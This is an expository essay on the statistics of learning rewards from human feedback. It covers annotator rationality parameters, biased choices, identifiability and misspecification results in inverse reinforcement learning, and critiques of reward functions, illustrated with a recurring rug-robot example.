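Training data for language models comes from many people, who may differ in reliability. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics involved, it is common to give each annotator their own $\beta$. A developer can then choose whom to ask as well as what to ask. *PEBS* (2026) estimates separate calibration settings for each rater and pulls them towards the group's settings, a standard method when there is little data from each person.

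In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) instead model a person's reliability, $\beta$, as a weighted sum of traits such as age, education and familiarity with language models. They learn the weights together with the reward, fixing the weight on one trait at 1 to set the scale.

They applied this to PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries scored answers from language models, and turned the scores into 42,306 comparisons. Relative to the baseline groups, being aged 55 to 64 added 0.28 to the estimated $\beta$, being somewhat familiar with language models added 0.20, and speaking fluent English added only 0.01. Being unsure whether one had directly used a language model subtracted 0.08. All four confidence intervals excluded zero.

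Liu and colleagues interpret the differences as differences in rationality, but the model assumes that everyone shares one reward function. If younger people like different answers from the majority, the model will estimate that they are less rational. The estimates are therefore better evidence that groups differ in how closely they follow the shared reward function than that some groups judge more carefully.

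### A different beta for each judgement

Using a single $\beta$ for each person is also crude, because someone can be reliable about cooking but unreliable about statistics. *RLHF-Blender* (2023) suggests building $\beta$ from separate terms for the kind of feedback, the task and the stage of training. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) lets $\beta$ vary with the situation, but reports only limited preliminary results.

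In May 2026, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, proposed setting $\beta$ separately for every judgement. A language model reads the question, the possible answers and the person's choice, and estimates the probability $D$ that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The coefficient is then

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-k(\theta - D)\right)}$$

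where $\theta$ is the threshold at which $\beta$ falls to one half and $k$ sets how sharply it falls. A choice that looks biased gets a $\beta$ near 0 and has little effect on the reward model. One of their examples is a puzzle about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

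They tested this on about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. The simulated annotators preferred the biased answer to the correct one three times out of four. A language model trained with the varying $\beta$ gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before this training. Models trained with a fixed or random $\beta$ were correct only about 1.7% of the time. When the simulated annotators chose the biased answer half of the time, accuracy was 82.7% with the varying $\beta$ and 47.9% with $\beta = 1$. Performance on a separate test of truthfulness did not change significantly.

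No fixed $\beta$ would have let the robot learn the right reward from annotators who were usually wrong. Suppose four people who care about the rug compare the short path with the detour, and three of them pick the short path because of some bias. With $\beta = 1$ for everyone, the robot's belief in R1 falls to 0.02. With $\beta = 0.1$ for everyone, it falls to 0.40, so the robot is less confident but still favours the wrong reward. If the robot uses 0.1 for the three biased answers and 1 for the other, its belief in R1 rises to 0.80.

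The robot can do this only because it has outside information about which answers to distrust. In their main test, Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge's systematic errors, after which it rated the biased answer as more biased than the correct one in 82.2% of pairs. Training with the varying $\beta$ beat training with a fixed one by over 80 percentage points for biases where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point where it was right less than 55% of the time. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the judge's ability to identify the right answers, not from a better model of the annotators.

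The method also departs from the choice rule, because it sets $\beta$ after seeing what the person chose. Horter and colleagues do this so that people who avoid a trap keep their full influence. Suppose an owner under R1 gets $\beta = 1$ for choosing the detour and 0.1 for choosing the short path. The formula then gives these choices probabilities of 0.88 and 0.45. Because these add up to 1.33 rather than 1, the formula no longer describes how a person chooses, though it still works for weighting evidence.

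Each test question had a correct answer, so discounting a wrong answer is easy to defend. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model override people's stated preferences risks paternalism. The risk is greater in matters of taste, where a judge might mistake an unusual preference for a bias.

### Acting on someone else's reward

Calibration does not need such a judge, but it does need people to pursue a reward they have been given. Ghosal and colleagues describe this as having to "incept" a reward function into a person's head, and they present the method as a way to study $\beta$, not as a practical procedure. They suggest that a robot could instead average over the rewards the person might have. This brings back the problem of scale unless the robot fixes the size of the reward in advance. If it does, $\beta$ reflects how strongly the person cares as well as how carefully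 they choose.

People may also be more or less reliable with a borrowed reward than with their own. In the seven-person study, a table of points for each colour stayed on the screen, but people have no such table for their own living rooms. An owner told to pretend that each step on the rug loses 2 points might forget this halfway through, but still remember to protect a rug they had just paid to have cleaned. If the robot estimated $\beta$ from the pretend task, it would then underestimate $\beta$ in real use, which is usually the safer error. It would overestimate $\beta$ for an owner who is good at counting points but has never thought about what the rug is worth to them.

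## Whether people choose this way at all

A robot that knows exactly which options its owner considered and has a good estimate of $\beta$ could still misread the owner, because people do not choose by the exponential rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the rule as widely used and useful, but notes that it has critics. The mildest criticism is that people's mistakes follow patterns that the rule leaves out. The most serious is that people may have no fixed reward function for a robot to learn.

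### Mistakes that lean the same way

Under the choice rule, mistakes are accidents, and the more a mistake costs the rarer it is. Real people also make the same mistakes repeatedly. They weigh losses more heavily than gains, neglect later rewards and overestimate their control over chance events. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with such biases to see how much a robot could learn from them. They started from the Bellman update, the standard way to calculate $V(s)$, the best total reward achievable from situation $s$:

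$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\left[r(s, a, s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later. Each bias changes one part of the formula. A low $\gamma$ models a myopic person, distorted probabilities model an optimist or a pessimist, and a distorted $r$ models a loss-averse person. Replacing the maximum with an exponential average models a Boltzmann-rational person.

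The simulated people acted in 20 small random environments, and a robot that knew their bias inferred which of 64 reward functions they had. With 30 steps of behaviour, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the robot learned more than it did from a perfectly rational person. Chan and colleagues picked the best strength of each bias afterwards, so the result shows that biases can help but not that they usually do.

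Biases help a robot infer people's rewards when they make people with different rewards behave differently. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four candidate reward functions. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them. After watching the short-sighted driver, the robot typically assigned the true reward function a probability of about 50%, compared with 25% after watching the driver who planned further ahead, which is no better than guessing among the four.

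Ordinary noise can be informative for the same reason. Suppose the owner in the rug example compares the short path with the detour, and the extra penalty for a step on the rug is either 2 or 4. An owner who never errs picks the detour in both cases. With $\beta = 1$, the owner picks the short path 12% of the time if the penalty is 2 but only 0.2% of the time if it is 4, so the frequency of mistakes shows which penalty applies.

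All this depends on the robot knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the robot treat every biased person as Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 10$, the wrong model did far more damage than the biases themselves. In some cases the robot would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour and keep its initial beliefs. The high $\beta$ may partly explain this.

The rug example shows how a consistent bias differs from carelessness. Suppose an owner who doesn't care about the rug looks only two steps ahead. All three paths begin with two steps worth −1 each, so the owner sees no difference between them and takes each path three times in nine crossings.

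| How the robot thinks the owner chooses | Belief in R1 after nine crossings |
|---|---|
| Compares complete paths, $\beta = 1$ | 0.99 |
| Compares complete paths, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.52 |
| Looks two steps ahead, $\beta = 1$ (correct) | 0.05 |
| Looks three steps ahead, $\beta = 1$ | 0.0002 |

In the top row the robot becomes almost certain that the owner minds about the rug, and watching more crossings would only make it more certain. Fitting $\beta$ is a partial remedy, because the best-fitting value for this owner is 0, at which the robot avoids the error but learns nothing. In the bottom row the robot assumes the wrong planning horizon for the owner and is overconfident, yet it reaches the right conclusion. Chan and colleagues likewise found in many of their simulations that knowing the type of bias without its exact strength was much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality.

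Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that no single model of feedback suits everyone and that models should depend on the person, the setting and the time. For example, a doctor may check a machine's advice more carefully than someone using a phone assistant, and anyone's motivation can fade during a long session. This is a position paper without experiments, and they concede that more realistic models will probably make learning harder. Letting $\beta$ vary between people and situations meets part of their demand, but no value of $\beta$ makes a model that compares complete paths describe a person who looks only two steps ahead.

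### What unlimited data cannot settle

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have studied these errors mathematically for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns a reward function from demonstrations. They score each action by its Q-value and assume the robot has seen enough to know exactly how often the person takes each action in each situation.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, begin with a robot whose model of the person is correct. Even this robot cannot fully determine the reward function. Someone with the reward function $r$ behaves exactly like someone with

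$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$ gives each situation any amount of credit. The person gains credit by arriving in a situation and pays it back on leaving, so no plan comes out ahead of another. This change is known as potential shaping. Behaviour also cannot reveal how a reward is divided among the possible outcomes of an action, as long as its average stays the same.

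For a Boltzmann-rational person with a known $\beta$, these are the only ambiguities. Neither affects how any two ways of behaving compare, so they do no harm if the robot stays in the environment where it learned. A robot that watches a perfectly rational person only learns which actions are best, and generally not how the others rank, just as it could not tell a rug penalty of 2 from one of 4.

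The ambiguities matter when the environment changes. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid where a robot trying to move right goes straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each outcome, and another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so a person would value trying to move right equally under either. If the grid stops being slippery, the robot always goes straight right, which earns 1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second. Without further assumptions about the reward, no amount of data from the slippery grid can show which function is correct.

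### When the model is slightly wrong

The theorems about incorrect models can seem to contradict one another because they use different definitions of error. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) uses two all-or-nothing tests. A learned reward function passes the weaker test if it has the same best behaviour as the true reward function, and the stronger test if both rank all possible behaviour in the same order.

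By the weaker test, the Boltzmann model tolerates a wide range of human error. The robot learns a reward function with the right best behaviour as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often, even if their mistakes don't follow the exponential rule. A model that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no error, because the robot has to treat every action the person takes as one of the best.

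By the stronger test, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong $\beta$. If the robot assumes twice the true value, it learns rewards half as large, which changes no ranking. The theorem assumes unlimited demonstrations and a robot that is free to rescale the reward. In simulations of limited feedback, a wrong $\beta$ caused serious errors. A robot that has seen one choice, or has only R1 and R2 to choose between, cannot compensate for a wrong $\beta$ by rescaling the reward.

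All-or-nothing tests cannot distinguish a small error from a large one. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) instead measure the distance between the learned and true reward functions. The distance is 0 if both functions rank all behaviour in the same order, 1 if the orders are exactly opposite, and about 0.5 if the functions are unrelated. It sets an upper bound on how much reward the robot can lose by optimising the wrong function.

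The table combines the results for a robot that uses the Boltzmann model:

| What the robot has wrong | Same best behaviour? | Same ranking of all behaviour? | Distance in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value of $\beta$ | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| The pattern of mistakes, though the person takes the best actions most often | Yes | Not guaranteed | Above 0 |
| The discount factor, however slightly | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | At least 0.5 |
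| How the person thinks the environment works, however slightly | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | At least 0.5 |
| Any small difference in how often the person takes each action | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Practically 1 |

Potential shaping explains the result for discounting. Suppose the owner values a reward one step later at 0.99 of its present value. A reward function could add 990 for stepping onto a doormat and subtract 1,000 for stepping off it one step later. The two cancel for this owner, so no behaviour could reveal whether the owner's reward function includes them. But a robot that uses a discount factor of 0.98 would value crossing the mat at an extra 10, twice the reward for reaching the goal.

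The bottom row has a different cause. An owner who very slightly prefers keeping off the rug and one who very slightly prefers walking on it both choose almost at random, so their behaviour is nearly the same even though their reward functions are opposites. Ruling out small rewards does not help, because a large reward function can still consist almost entirely of potential shaping, which has no effect on behaviour.

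Skalse and Abate conclude that learning preferences from demonstrations is highly sensitive to mild errors in the model. That is correct about guarantees, but it doesn't imply that typical errors are large. One bad pair of reward functions is enough for a model to fail their definition, even if the pair is unrealistic, such as one with a reward of 990 for stepping onto a doormat. They acknowledge that restricting the candidate reward functions may remove such cases. With only R1 and R2 as candidates, the sensitivity disappears. If the owner's discount factor is 0.9, seeing the detour should raise the robot's belief in R1 to 0.85, and a robot that ignores discounting would raise it to 0.87. The restriction is safe only if the true reward function is among the candidates.

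A wrong discount factor also does less harm to behaviour than to the reward function. If the robot plans with the same wrong factor it used for learning, in the same environment, the two errors cancel and it takes the actions the owner took most often. Skalse and Abate say that they are mainly interested in finding out what people want, and that an inaccurate reward function may not matter to someone who only wants to imitate behaviour. But a robot that only needs to copy its owner in a familiar room has little use for a reward function. The reason to learn one is to act well in rooms where the owner has never given a demonstration, and the theorems don't guarantee that the robot will do so.

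### Telling values from biases

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's reward function from the model of how they choose. A robot therefore cannot avoid the risk of a wrong model just by learning both together from behaviour. The simplest case is the reversal that Hosseini and colleagues found when comparing trainers. An owner who dislikes walking on the rug behaves exactly like one with a negative $\beta$ who loves it.

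Choosing the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well does not help here, because reversing the signs of $\beta$ and the reward makes a theory hardly any more complicated. Skalse and Abate report that Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a learner looking for the simplest combination of reward function and behavioural model will always have degenerate solutions available.

A robot can also confuse explanations that are less far-fetched than a person who always acts against their own interests. The owner who took each path three times might be short-sighted and indifferent to the rug, or far-sighted, unhappy with the rug and often careless. The robot needs some assumption from outside the data to decide between these explanations.

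In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues suggest assuming that people make reasonable use of limited time, memory and attention, an idea known as resource rationality. Habits, for example, save people the effort of planning. A robot that makes this assumption would expect more mistakes in hard problems than in easy ones, and give more weight to decisions a person had thought about for longer. It would also have a reason to reject the idea that its owner always does the opposite of what they want, since working out the best action only to avoid it saves no effort.

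This is a better assumption than simplicity because psychologists can test it on people whose aims they know. But the robot cannot confirm it from the behaviour it is trying to interpret. The framework of Jeon and colleagues makes a similar but cruder assumption by requiring $\beta$ to be positive. Armstrong and Mindermann's result therefore shows that a good fit to someone's choices cannot prove the framework right, though it does not show that the framework is wrong.

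### What the person saw and knew

In the theorem about how the environment works, the person's beliefs about the environment are what count. A robot with a perfect map of the room can still have the wrong model if its owner's map is bad. A similar problem arises when people judge behaviour they have only partly seen, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

Suppose the rug robot's owner does care about the rug (R1) but watches through a hall camera that shows the robot leaving and arriving, not the path it took. The owner compares a 4-step trip with a 6-step trip. They know the 6-step trip avoided the rug and believe there is a probability $q$ that the 4-step trip crossed it. To this owner, the 4-step trip is then worth $1 - 4q$ on average, and the 6-step trip is worth −1.

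If it never occurs to the owner that the robot might have crossed the rug, $q$ is 0 and the owner picks the faster trip 88% of the time. An owner who doesn't mind the robot crossing the rug would do the same, so the choice is no evidence of whether the owner minds. But a robot that assumes its owner saw everything lowers its belief in R1 from 0.5 to 0.12, and starts crossing the rug where the camera cannot see it. This happens even though the owner picked the better of the two trips as they understood them.

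The framework can represent this by having the grounding function map each clip to the trajectories that the person thinks might have produced it, instead of the one that did. If the owner is suspicious, with $q = 0.75$, they prefer the slower trip 73% of the time. A robot that knows this raises its belief in R1 to 0.86 when the owner picks the slower trip. But the robot needs a value for $q$, and it cannot infer both what the owner believes and what they want from the choice, because an unsuspecting owner who minds about the rug gives the same answers as an owner who doesn't mind.

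People can also be unsure what they want. An owner with a new rug may not know that footprints bother them until they see some. Lindner and El-Assady object that most models of feedback are static, although people learn about a system as they use it. Suppose the owner prefers the short path in five comparisons, then notices the footprints and prefers the detour in the next five. The order of the answers doesn't affect the product rule's result, so the robot's belief in R1 ends at 0.5, as if the owner had never answered. Fitting $\beta$ to all ten answers gives 0, so the robot would conclude that the owner chooses at random. Using only the last five answers would give a belief in R1 above 0.9999.

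A robot could give recent feedback more weight, or treat early choices as guesses by someone who does not yet know their own reward function. With either method, the robot must tell a change of mind from a mistake. If the owner picks the detour once after choosing the short path five times, it could be a mistake or a change of mind. Waiting for more choices helps the robot tell which only if the owner's preferences have settled.

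### Whether there is a fixed reward to find

The critics so far assume that a person has a reward function, however badly their choices express it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question that assumption. One of their arguments is that people sometimes choose between goods they cannot put on a common scale. They give the example of someone deciding whether to stay in a democratic country, where they are at severe risk of poverty, or move to one that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may think neither that one option is better nor that the two are equally good. They also cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete in this way.

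A reward function cannot represent two options as incomparable, because any two numbers are either equal or unequal. Incomparable options differ from equal ones in what happens when one option improves slightly. Suppose the person chooses each country half of the time, and someone then offers a relocation grant worth 1 unit of reward. If the two options were equal before, the rule with $\beta = 1$ predicts that the person will now choose to move 73% of the time. Someone who cannot compare freedom with security may be just as torn as before. Setting $\beta$ to 0 would reproduce their indecision, but it would also predict that they choose at random between moving with the grant and moving without it.

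Another argument concerns preferences about how events unfold over time, such as wanting to keep a promise. A reward that depends only on the current situation and action cannot express this unless the description of the situation includes the promise. Jeon and colleagues largely avoid the problem by giving a reward to the whole trajectory, but far more reward functions then fit the same behaviour. If a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges, they may like apples more, or they may value exactly that sequence of purchases and nothing else. In the rug example, a reward function that gives a million points to whichever path the owner took would make that path practically certain, so it would fit better than R1 or R2 and could be excluded only by restricting the candidate reward functions.

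Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct preferences from reasons, and that a robot needs to know those reasons to predict what someone would want in a new situation. One owner may avoid the rug because it is drying and another because it belonged to a grandparent. Both choose the same path today, but once the rug dries, only the second owner will still avoid it. A designer could add dampness and sentimental value as features of the reward function, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that concepts such as helpfulness are hard to reduce to features, because judging whether an act was helpful requires working out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act contributed to it.

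Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options separately by each value that matters, combines the evaluations where possible, and then decides from the resulting preferences, which may have gaps. This describes the emigrant better than a single number does, but it leaves more for the robot to learn, and they do not test it. They suspect that choices alone may carry too little information about people's values, and suggest using language models for knowledge of what evaluative words mean.

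They conclude only that reward learning is unsuitable outside narrow tasks and settings where people are willing to trade their values off against one another. Weighing two extra steps against footprints on a rug is a suitable case, as are most of the robot tasks in the experiments on the framework. Comparing answers from a general-purpose assistant is often unsuitable. A person asked to choose between a kind answer and a frank one may have no settled view of how much frankness to give up for kindness, but training will still infer a trade-off from their choice.

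### Does the framework rule anything out

The framework can be defended as a usable approximation that a modeller can improve by changing the choice set, the grounding function or $\beta$. Many of the problems above can be repaired this way. If a person overlooks an option, the modeller can remove it from the choice set. For someone who overestimates their control over events, the modeller can use a grounding function that maps each option to the outcomes that person expects.

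Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, account for repeated mistakes by modelling a person as choosing a whole policy, a rule for what to do in every situation, instead of choosing afresh at each step. Someone whose policy contains an error repeats it whenever the situation recurs, and a robot can adapt to this after observing them briefly. In their experiments, the model predicted people's behaviour better than the usual Boltzmann rule. It fits the definition of a reward-rational choice, because the options are policies and the grounding function maps each one to the trajectories it produces. Laidlaw and Dragan expect the model to improve reward learning too, but leave that to later work.

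Biases in how people value outcomes are harder to accommodate. Loss aversion, for example, changes neither the options nor what the person expects to happen. If the robot's owner feels a loss twice as strongly as they would on reflection, the robot can only record the loss as twice as bad, treating the bias as part of what the owner wants. Sometimes that is the right interpretation, but the formula provides no way to tell when it is.

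So flexible a scheme may not claim anything. In a single situation it does not. Take any set of options and any probabilities above zero with which someone chooses them. If each option leads to its own trajectory, give that trajectory the reward

$$r(\psi(c)) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log P(c)$$

and the choice rule reproduces the probabilities exactly. A person who chose by rolling dice would count as reward-rational.

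The framework makes predictions once the modeller fixes the rewards, the grounding and $\beta$, and applies them to more than one situation. Suppose someone picks option A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. The odds are about 2.7 to 1 in each case, so under the framework the odds of A over C must be about 7.4 to 1, or A 88% of the time. If the person picks A over C 99% of the time, no choice of rewards and $\beta$ can fit all three figures. The relocation grant and adding near-copies of an option are similar tests.

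Some versions of the framework have already failed tests like these. The Boltzmann rule failed in Bobu and colleagues' experiment with near-copies, and the formula for praise failed in the virtual dog experiment if trainers expected the dog to repeat itself. Neither failure refutes the general definition, because a modeller can always try another choice set or grounding function. The definition is better understood as a language for stating models of feedback than as a theory of how people choose. The models can be tested if the modeller fixes them before looking at the data. If someone adjusts the grounding function until a person's past choices make sense, the fit is not evidence that the inferred reward is correct.

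Researchers can also check whether a particular model is a usable approximation by giving people a known reward and watching what they do. Laidlaw and Dragan point out that a model that cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known cannot recover an unknown reward from behaviour. For demonstrations, Skalse and Abate's theorem suggests that the exact frequencies of people's mistakes matter less than whether the best action in each situation is also the most common one. If it is, the Boltzmann model can still lead to the right behaviour in that environment despite a good deal of error. The short-sighted owner fails this check because they take the short path no more often than the long detour. A researcher who had told them to act on R2 would see this within a few dozen crossings.
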